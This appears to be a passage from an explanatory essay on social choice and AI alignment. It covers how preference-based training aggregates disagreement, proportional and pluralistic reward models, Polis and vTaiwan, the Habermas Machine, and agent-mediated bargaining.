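B is also the Condorcet winner here, so few members would object. But the trained model has the Borda count's sensitivity to a third option. Suppose instead that 51 people rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. The Borda totals are 149 for B, 102 for A and 49 for C, so the model would favour B, although a majority puts A first and A would win if C were left out.

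Everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse rewording of B. Conitzer and colleagues warn that the Borda count is badly vulnerable to such *clones*, and that near-identical answers may be common when people judge a chatbot. A's 51 supporters could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The totals would then be 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B.

### Who picks the pairs, and where training starts

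The match with the Borda count fails if people compare some pairs more often than others. In the same example, if nobody compares B with C, A gets the highest score because it wins 51% of its comparisons with each of the others. If people compare A with each rival 100 times, B can take the lead by winning just three comparisons with C and losing none. Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore change the winner even if every answer is honest.

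The result also depends on how the language model answered before this training. Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Holliday and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a model initially recommends A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and developers train it on the co-operative's comparisons. With β = 1, it will still recommend A 72% of the time, but with β = 0.1, it will recommend B 97% of the time.

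### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20 each gain 10. Including it brings a net gain of 120 units, but when users compare answers with and without it, 80% pick the one without.

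Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn against simply giving more weight to strong preferences, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

### When scores depend on features

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it cannot give each answer an independent score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple case they call *linear social choice*. Each answer has numerical features, and the model scores it by a weighted sum of them. Each person ranks answers the same way, but with their own weights.

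Ge and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry fit, along with a broad family of similar methods, can then violate unanimity. Suppose two-thirds of people judge answers only by helpfulness, one-third judge them only by safety, and they compare all pairs of these four answers equally often:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score, relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 53 | −0.02 |
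| Y | 10 | 20 | 0.37 |
| Z | 50 | 0 | 0.86 |

Everyone prefers X to W, because X is both more helpful and safer, yet X gets the lower score. In every other pair, the more helpful answer is less safe, and most people pick the more helpful one. The best fit therefore gives safety a negative weight, and X loses more from its three extra points of safety than it gains from its one extra point of helpfulness.

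Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the score comes from a more flexible formula, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. They suggest changing the data instead. With a weighted-sum score, unanimity holds if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Developers can easily rescale the differences, but covering every direction evenly may require new comparisons.

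These results show that failures are possible, but don't show how often they happen in real training. Thousands of people also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the answer with the most victories among those that some set of weights could put there. It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. The rule reproduces the majority's ranking whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. In the example it returns Z, Y, X, W, the ranking of the two-thirds who care about helpfulness, and the people who care about safety have no influence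 on the result.

### Averaging people's weights

Another approach is to fit a separate set of weights for each person and then average the weights. Researchers proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) tested whether this method treats minorities fairly. They used a model with two groups, where everyone within a group agrees.

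Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and a wider angle between the arrows means that the groups disagree more often. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
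| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its 30% share, and it gets least when the groups disagree most.

Misreporting makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction just enough to make the average match its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. There is no stable outcome if the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed.

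Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using their weights is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it leaves a serious decision to chance and ignores everyone else.

### Proportional answers

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Comparisons alone do not reveal that share. Suppose every pair among A, B and C splits 50–50. Half the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. But the splits would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, and then A would be nobody's favourite.

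But comparisons do limit how many members can have a given option as their favourite. If only 35% of members prefer C to B, no more than 35% can have C as their favourite. Kim and colleagues set each option's limit at the smallest share of members who prefer it to any single rival, and choose the option with probability proportional to that limit.

| Project | First choices | Upper limit | Probability |
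|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 60% | 44% |
| C | 35% | 35% | 26% |

In the co-operative, every project's probability is at least 74% of its share of first choices. The guarantee can be much weaker with more options. Kim and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can guarantee more than 2/*M* of each share for every possible group, where *M* is the number of options. They also proved that no proportional method can always choose the Condorcet winner.

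Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendation to a random film 78% of the time, but it never recommended some of the films that people ranked first. The proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its share, but people preferred its recommendation to a random film only 60% of the time. The trade-off was much smaller when the researchers trained a small language model on answers in different styles. With the proportional method, the model's answers beat the untrained model's 84% of the time, compared with 85% for DPO, and the lowest ratio of probability to share rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Another language model classified the answers, which adds error to these figures.

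### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can also record disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each answer a range of possible scores. In their dataset, some people had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but the data didn't label which criterion each choice was based on. The model's estimates had far more unexplained variation on the combined data than on either half, so the method could detect that people's choices depended on information missing from the data.

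The ranges also helped with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers instead used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, so that answers some people would strongly reject scored low, the share fell to 13%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

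Halpern (2025), in *New Paradigms in Social Choice*, argues that any single model has inherent limits, whatever the training method. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore train several reward models. They aim for *pairwise calibration*, which means that if 70% of people prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should too. For the co-operative, three models with weights of 40%, 25% and 35%, one for each ranking in the profile, would be perfectly calibrated.

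The method does not require data on who made each comparison or which group they belong to. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed depends on how much error developers will accept, not on how many people there are. In their experiments, small sets of models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single model. Developers could show users several answers, let users pick the model that suits them, or choose a model at random for each request.

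Separate models also have drawbacks. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate models could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may conflict. They are also not an option when a government needs one system for all its citizens.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make aggregation a visible step. Developers would ask several people to rank the same set of answers, combine the rankings using a voting rule chosen in advance, and then begin training. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers another way to do this. It provides training formulas that each correspond to a different classical voting rule, so developers could select a rule by selecting a formula.

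Whoever chooses the rule has to defend it, because every rule favours some value that people can reasonably reject. Majority rule gives the larger side everything, even when it is larger by one person. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable for a reward model, because a shift from 49% to 51% support would reverse the model's behaviour. Averaging can produce a compromise that nobody wanted, and it gives the minority less than its share. Proportionality protects minorities, but if 5% of people approved of a chatbot helping with a crime, few people would want it to help 5% of the time.

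Halpern and colleagues address that last problem by removing reward models that disagree too often with the population, and prove that this need not reduce calibration much. But this filter cannot distinguish a dangerous view from one that is merely unpopular.

Proportionality can also fail the minority it is supposed to help. If 20% of students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a chatbot that mentions it in a random 20% of conversations will miss four in five of those students. Asking each student about their family's income would work better.

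## Can a group reach a shared position by dialogue or bargaining instead of a vote?

A vote can only choose among the options on the ballot, even if most voters would have preferred another, and it gives the losing side nothing. Dialogue can produce options that nobody had thought of when the discussion began, and bargaining can compensate people for a result they dislike. Both take a lot of time, which is one reason large groups usually vote. Software that reads hundreds of opinions, or negotiates for its user, could make both methods practical for more people.

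### Voting on one another's statements

Polis, an open-source platform from 2012, lets thousands of people discuss a subject without replying to each other. It works in five steps.

1. The organiser writes some opening statements, such as "The building should be open at weekends."
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long.
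3. The software fills in each missing vote with the statement's average and places everyone on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together.
4. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups.
5. It picks out the statements that set the groups apart and those that find support in all of them.

A statement can have the most support overall without being popular in every group. Suppose the software finds one group of 70 members and another of 30. One statement has the support of 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, while a second has the support of 70% of each. The first has more support overall, by 72.5% to 70%, but only the second is popular in both groups. Developers call this kind of support across groups *group-informed consensus*, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as a high estimated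 chance of approval both inside and outside any given group.

The groups Polis identifies are less solid than a published map suggests. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations. The software always looks for at least two groups, so it will divide even a population that has no real factions. Each update also starts from the previous grouping, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations, though neither number is necessarily right. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the standard technique Polis uses to draw the map was not designed for yes-or-no data.

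Polis also influences which statements people see. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. The software gives priority to statements with more agreement, weighting them in proportion to the square of (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2). After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports therefore gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise equal one that everyone rejects. This might help explain why 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. A bug removed these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using conversations from that period to test this explanation.

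### What became of Taiwan's agreements

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic hackers built after protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014. According to Shareable, it ran a four-week survey about the ride-hailing company Uber in the summer of 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that participants split into a group that favoured Uber and an opposing group about twice as large. Each side then began writing statements the other might accept, on subjects such as insurance and passenger safety. Seven statements won almost universal approval, including "Private passenger vehicles should be registered." After face-to-face talks with Uber and taxi drivers, the government adopted similar rules.

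The agreement did not last. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) reports that Uber made a deal with the transport ministry in 2017 to work through car-rental firms. Taxi companies kept objecting that Uber was undercutting them, and in 2019 the ministry required rental firms to charge by the hour or day. Uber had to join a government taxi programme, where its fares were almost the same as an ordinary taxi's. The two sides could agree on the "fair regulatory regime" that one of the seven statements called for without agreeing on whether Uber could charge less than a taxi.

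On Join, a government petition site that also uses Polis, people debated caning as a punishment for drunk driving and sexual assault. Supporters, opponents and people who thought caning too mild eventually agreed on ways to prevent the crimes, such as alcohol locks in cars. They may have found a better question, or just left the question of caning unanswered. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that the most widely approved points can be less relevant, so a search for common ground should also consider how much each issue matters.

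Even a specific agreement has no force if the government can ignore it. In 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a long dispute over selling alcohol online. They recommended payment by credit card and collection from convenience stores, where staff could check buyers' ages. The government put their recommendations into a draft bill within two months, but a new administration withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. By August 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases and said that 80% had led to "decisive government action". Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, later said the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018 (Noveck, *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*). Volunteers now run it without direct government support (People Powered, *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*).

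### Drafting one statement for everyone

Polis can only select from statements that people have written, whereas Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Each member of a small group first writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write and select a set of revised statements. Members rank these too, then choose between the winners of the two rounds.

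In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's statement or a human mediator's | People preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement or the first one | People preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
| Agreement within groups, before and after | Rose by about 8 points |
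| The same, when people only read and rated each other's opinions | No change |

Agreement here is the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that moves from 3–2 to 4–1 gains 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is like one person changing sides in one of every five groups.

The human mediators were participants with some training, not professionals. They received a bonus for each statement the group preferred, and they could not revise after criticism. The result shows that the system writes a better first draft than a motivated amateur. The benefit of revision is better established, because in a further experiment people also preferred statements based on their criticisms to new statements that did not use them.

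Minority opinions were fairly represented in the text. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the wording. People's positions still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, than towards the minority, which grew in 20% to 26%.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, are more cautious about using the system in politics. They call it promising but "not a panacea", and do not know whether people would take part in good faith when a real decision was at stake. The experiments used groups of about five, and statements written to win the approval of thousands might be short and bland, the same tension between support and specificity that Low and colleagues found on Habermolt.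 The prediction model may also be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. One remedy would be to let participants see and correct their predicted rankings. Hostile or insincere inputs can also distort any consensus that software drafts.

For larger groups, the 2026 paper suggests working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could check the statement at every level, which they could not do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But layers can magnify a minority's influence. If each level went by simple majority, a position could win with six supporters at six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. If those 216 supporters were spread evenly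 over the tables, the position would lose at every table.

### Choosing a few statements that represent everyone

A group that disagrees deeply may be better served by several clear statements than by one vague one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a way to choose them with a guarantee of fair representation. Suppose the co-operative wants four statements that together describe its members' views. Each statement should represent a quarter of the 100 members. The members would rate some possible statements like this, from 0 to 6:

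| Statement | 40 who rank A, B, C | 25 who rank B, C, A | 35 who rank C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Build B | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Build C | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Get new quotes and build the cheapest | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each round of the process finds a statement and a group of 25 people that make the lowest rating within the group as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 25 people aside, and repeats. Here the first three rounds can choose "Build A" for 25 of A's supporters, "Build B" for all 25 of B's, and "Build C" for 25 of C's. That leaves 15 people who want A and 10 who want C. The best statement for this mixed group is the one about new quotes, which they all rate 4.

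The guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. With *n* people and *k* statements, the process assigns each statement to *n*/*k* people, give or take one. No group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some statement at some level θ or higher, yet all be assigned statements they rate below θ. The guarantee covers every statement anybody could write, including those not on the list.

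To see why it holds, suppose 25 people would all rate some statement at least 5. When the process first sets one of them aside, all 25 are still available, so it could have chosen that statement for them. Anything it chose instead must have a lowest rating of at least 5, so the person it set aside gets a statement they rate at least 5.

This rules out a list of four inoffensive compromises. If every statement were about new quotes, A's 40 supporters would each get a statement they rate 4, although they would all rate "Build A" at 6. But the guarantee is certain to protect only one member of such a group. In the example, 15 of A's supporters get the compromise even though "Build A" is on the list, because each statement can represent only 25 people. Without that limit, a list could give a popular view and its opposite equal space, which *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a sequel, calls highly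 misleading.

The proof assumes a language model that predicts ratings perfectly and always writes the best possible statement. In tests, GPT-4o put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time. It was poor at finding people who might agree, so Fish and colleagues used a separate clustering program for that.

They then used the whole process to reduce 100 Americans' opinions on abortion to five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched each person to one of them. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is impressive for a subject on which people disagree so strongly, but it was possible because nobody had to compromise. The five statements describe opinions without choosing a policy. Similarly, the co-operative with its four statements would still have to decide what to build.

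### Paying for agreement

Bargaining can settle a dispute even when people still want different things. Rosa would pay up to $60 a month to use a noisy saw on Saturday mornings, and her neighbour Sam would accept the noise for $40 a month. If Sam has a right to quiet, Rosa can pay him $50, which leaves each of them $10 better off than if she hadn't used the saw. If Rosa has a right to make noise, Sam would pay at most $40 to stop her, so she keeps sawing and pays him nothing. She uses the saw in both cases because it is worth more to her than quiet is to him, but compared with having quiet mornings, Sam is $10 better off in the first case and $40 worse off in the second.

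The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many such conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap, but it often isn't. If finding each other, haggling and checking that both keep their word costs Rosa and Sam more than $20 in time, the deal is not worth making. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could remove most of these costs. In one of his examples, an agent for the parents of a child with asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery company's agent then pays or picks another route, and neighbours' agents drop the price to zero for a woman in labour who needs to reach a hospital.

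Payments could also change the co-operative's choice. Suppose one unit of utility is worth $100 to every member and a middle choice is worth 0.1 units. B wins the pairwise votes, but replacing it with A would be worth $90 to each of A's 40 supporters, or $3,600 in total. The switch would cost B's 25 supporters $100 each and C's 35 supporters $10 each, or $2,850 in total. A's supporters could compensate everyone else and still be $750 ahead.

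### Where bargains break down

Rosa and Sam each have a reason to hide their numbers. If she says the saw is worth only $45 to her and he says he needs $55, they will miss a deal that would have helped both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two people keep their valuations private, and either might turn out to have the higher one, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without money from outside. If each knows only that the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's figure is at least $25 above the seller's. It achieves 84% of the possible gains on average, but Rosa and Sam, whose figures are $20 apart, would not make a deal.

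Faster agents do not solve this problem, because the obstacle is what each side doesn't know about the other. The problem also gets worse in large groups. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a shared project needs everybody's consent, the chance of a deal can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is clearly worth its cost. Each of A's 40 supporters would like the other 39 to pay, and each of the other 60 members could hold out for a larger payment.

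Krier proposes that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that honesty is the best strategy, since everyone receives the same price and exaggerating only puts the deal at risk. But this is true only for people whose figures don't affect the price. Suppose a deal is worth $60 to Rosa, and her three neighbours would accept $10, $12 and $18. She would pay $18 to each, or $54 in total, but the third neighbour could claim $19 and get it. If the club instead fixed the price at $15 before anyone entered a figure, exaggerating would gain nothing, but the third neighbour would refuse. The deal would then fail, even though the three needed only $40 between them.

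He also suggests a regular tax on the prices that persistent holdouts claim. This would discourage bluffing, but would also charge people who honestly want a high price.

*Unequal wealth.* As with the pivot mechanism, the same sum means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so Sam might accept $40 for a lost morning's sleep while a rich neighbour refuses $400. Noise and pollution would then move to poorer streets, with everyone's consent. Krier would reserve payment for matters such as delivery routes and give everyone an equal vote on others, such as a neighbourhood's character. He also expects agents to help poor residents by organising 10,000 of them into a coalition within moments. A coalition would stop a company from making separate deals with each resident, but it would still accept a low price if each member would. The group also needs a vote or a constitution first to decide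 which matters are for sale and who starts with which rights, because payment cannot settle those questions fairly.

*Unequal agents.* If Rosa's agent works out that Sam would accept $40, it can offer $41, which gives Rosa $19 of the $20 gain and Sam $1. Sam ends up worse off than with no deal only if his own agent underestimates his minimum and accepts, say, $30. In the Columbia studies described earlier, digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, so such losses might fall mostly on people with lower incomes and less education.

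In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. A group of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs of bargainers, and a group of 10,000 has about 50 million. If sending offers is free, agents have little reason to hold any back. A small fee for each offer would reduce the number sent, but bring back some of the transaction costs that agents were supposed to remove. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make new kinds of markets possible by making it easier to find out what people want and check who they are. They conclude that evidence is needed to determine the overall effect on welfare.

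### Does dialogue measure preferences or change them?

Bargaining changes what people get but not their preferences. Sam dislikes the noise as much after Rosa pays him as before. Dialogue can change people's preferences, but it can also reveal agreement that already existed. When Uber's supporters and opponents both backed insurance for passengers, they may have wanted it all along and only needed somebody to propose it. Polis participants normally vote on a statement once, so their votes do not show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

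The Habermas Machine experiments recorded people's positions before and after deliberation. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. In one of the larger experiments, people said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator wrote the preferred statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI specifically.

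Other kinds of AI help can improve a conversation without changing people's positions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each online political argument an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither side's policy positions changed.

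Some critics think agreement is the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe that Habermas never argued for steering discussion towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply to this kind of concern in their 2024 paper, saying that people may endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, and that several views can survive the process.

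Convergence alone doesn't show that people's new positions are better than their old ones. The developers trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people would endorse, so agreement shows that the training worked, not that anyone became better informed. The system does not check facts, and the virtual assembly left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. The researchers tested whether groups had changed position because the AI's statements favored one side, and found no evidence that they had. But they measured positions immediately afterwards, when people may still have been going along with the group.

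The quality of the discussion matters more if people form some of their preferences only when asked. A change of view can reasonably be called an improvement if it came from learning something true and the person still holds the new view weeks later, after hearing the objections that the group statement left out. A member who drops an objection because four others have approved a well-written paragraph has less reason to trust the result. A group could make the difference easier to see by publishing its members' private positions from before and after the discussion, along with the statement. Readers could then ask what persuaded the extra 15% on the prison question.
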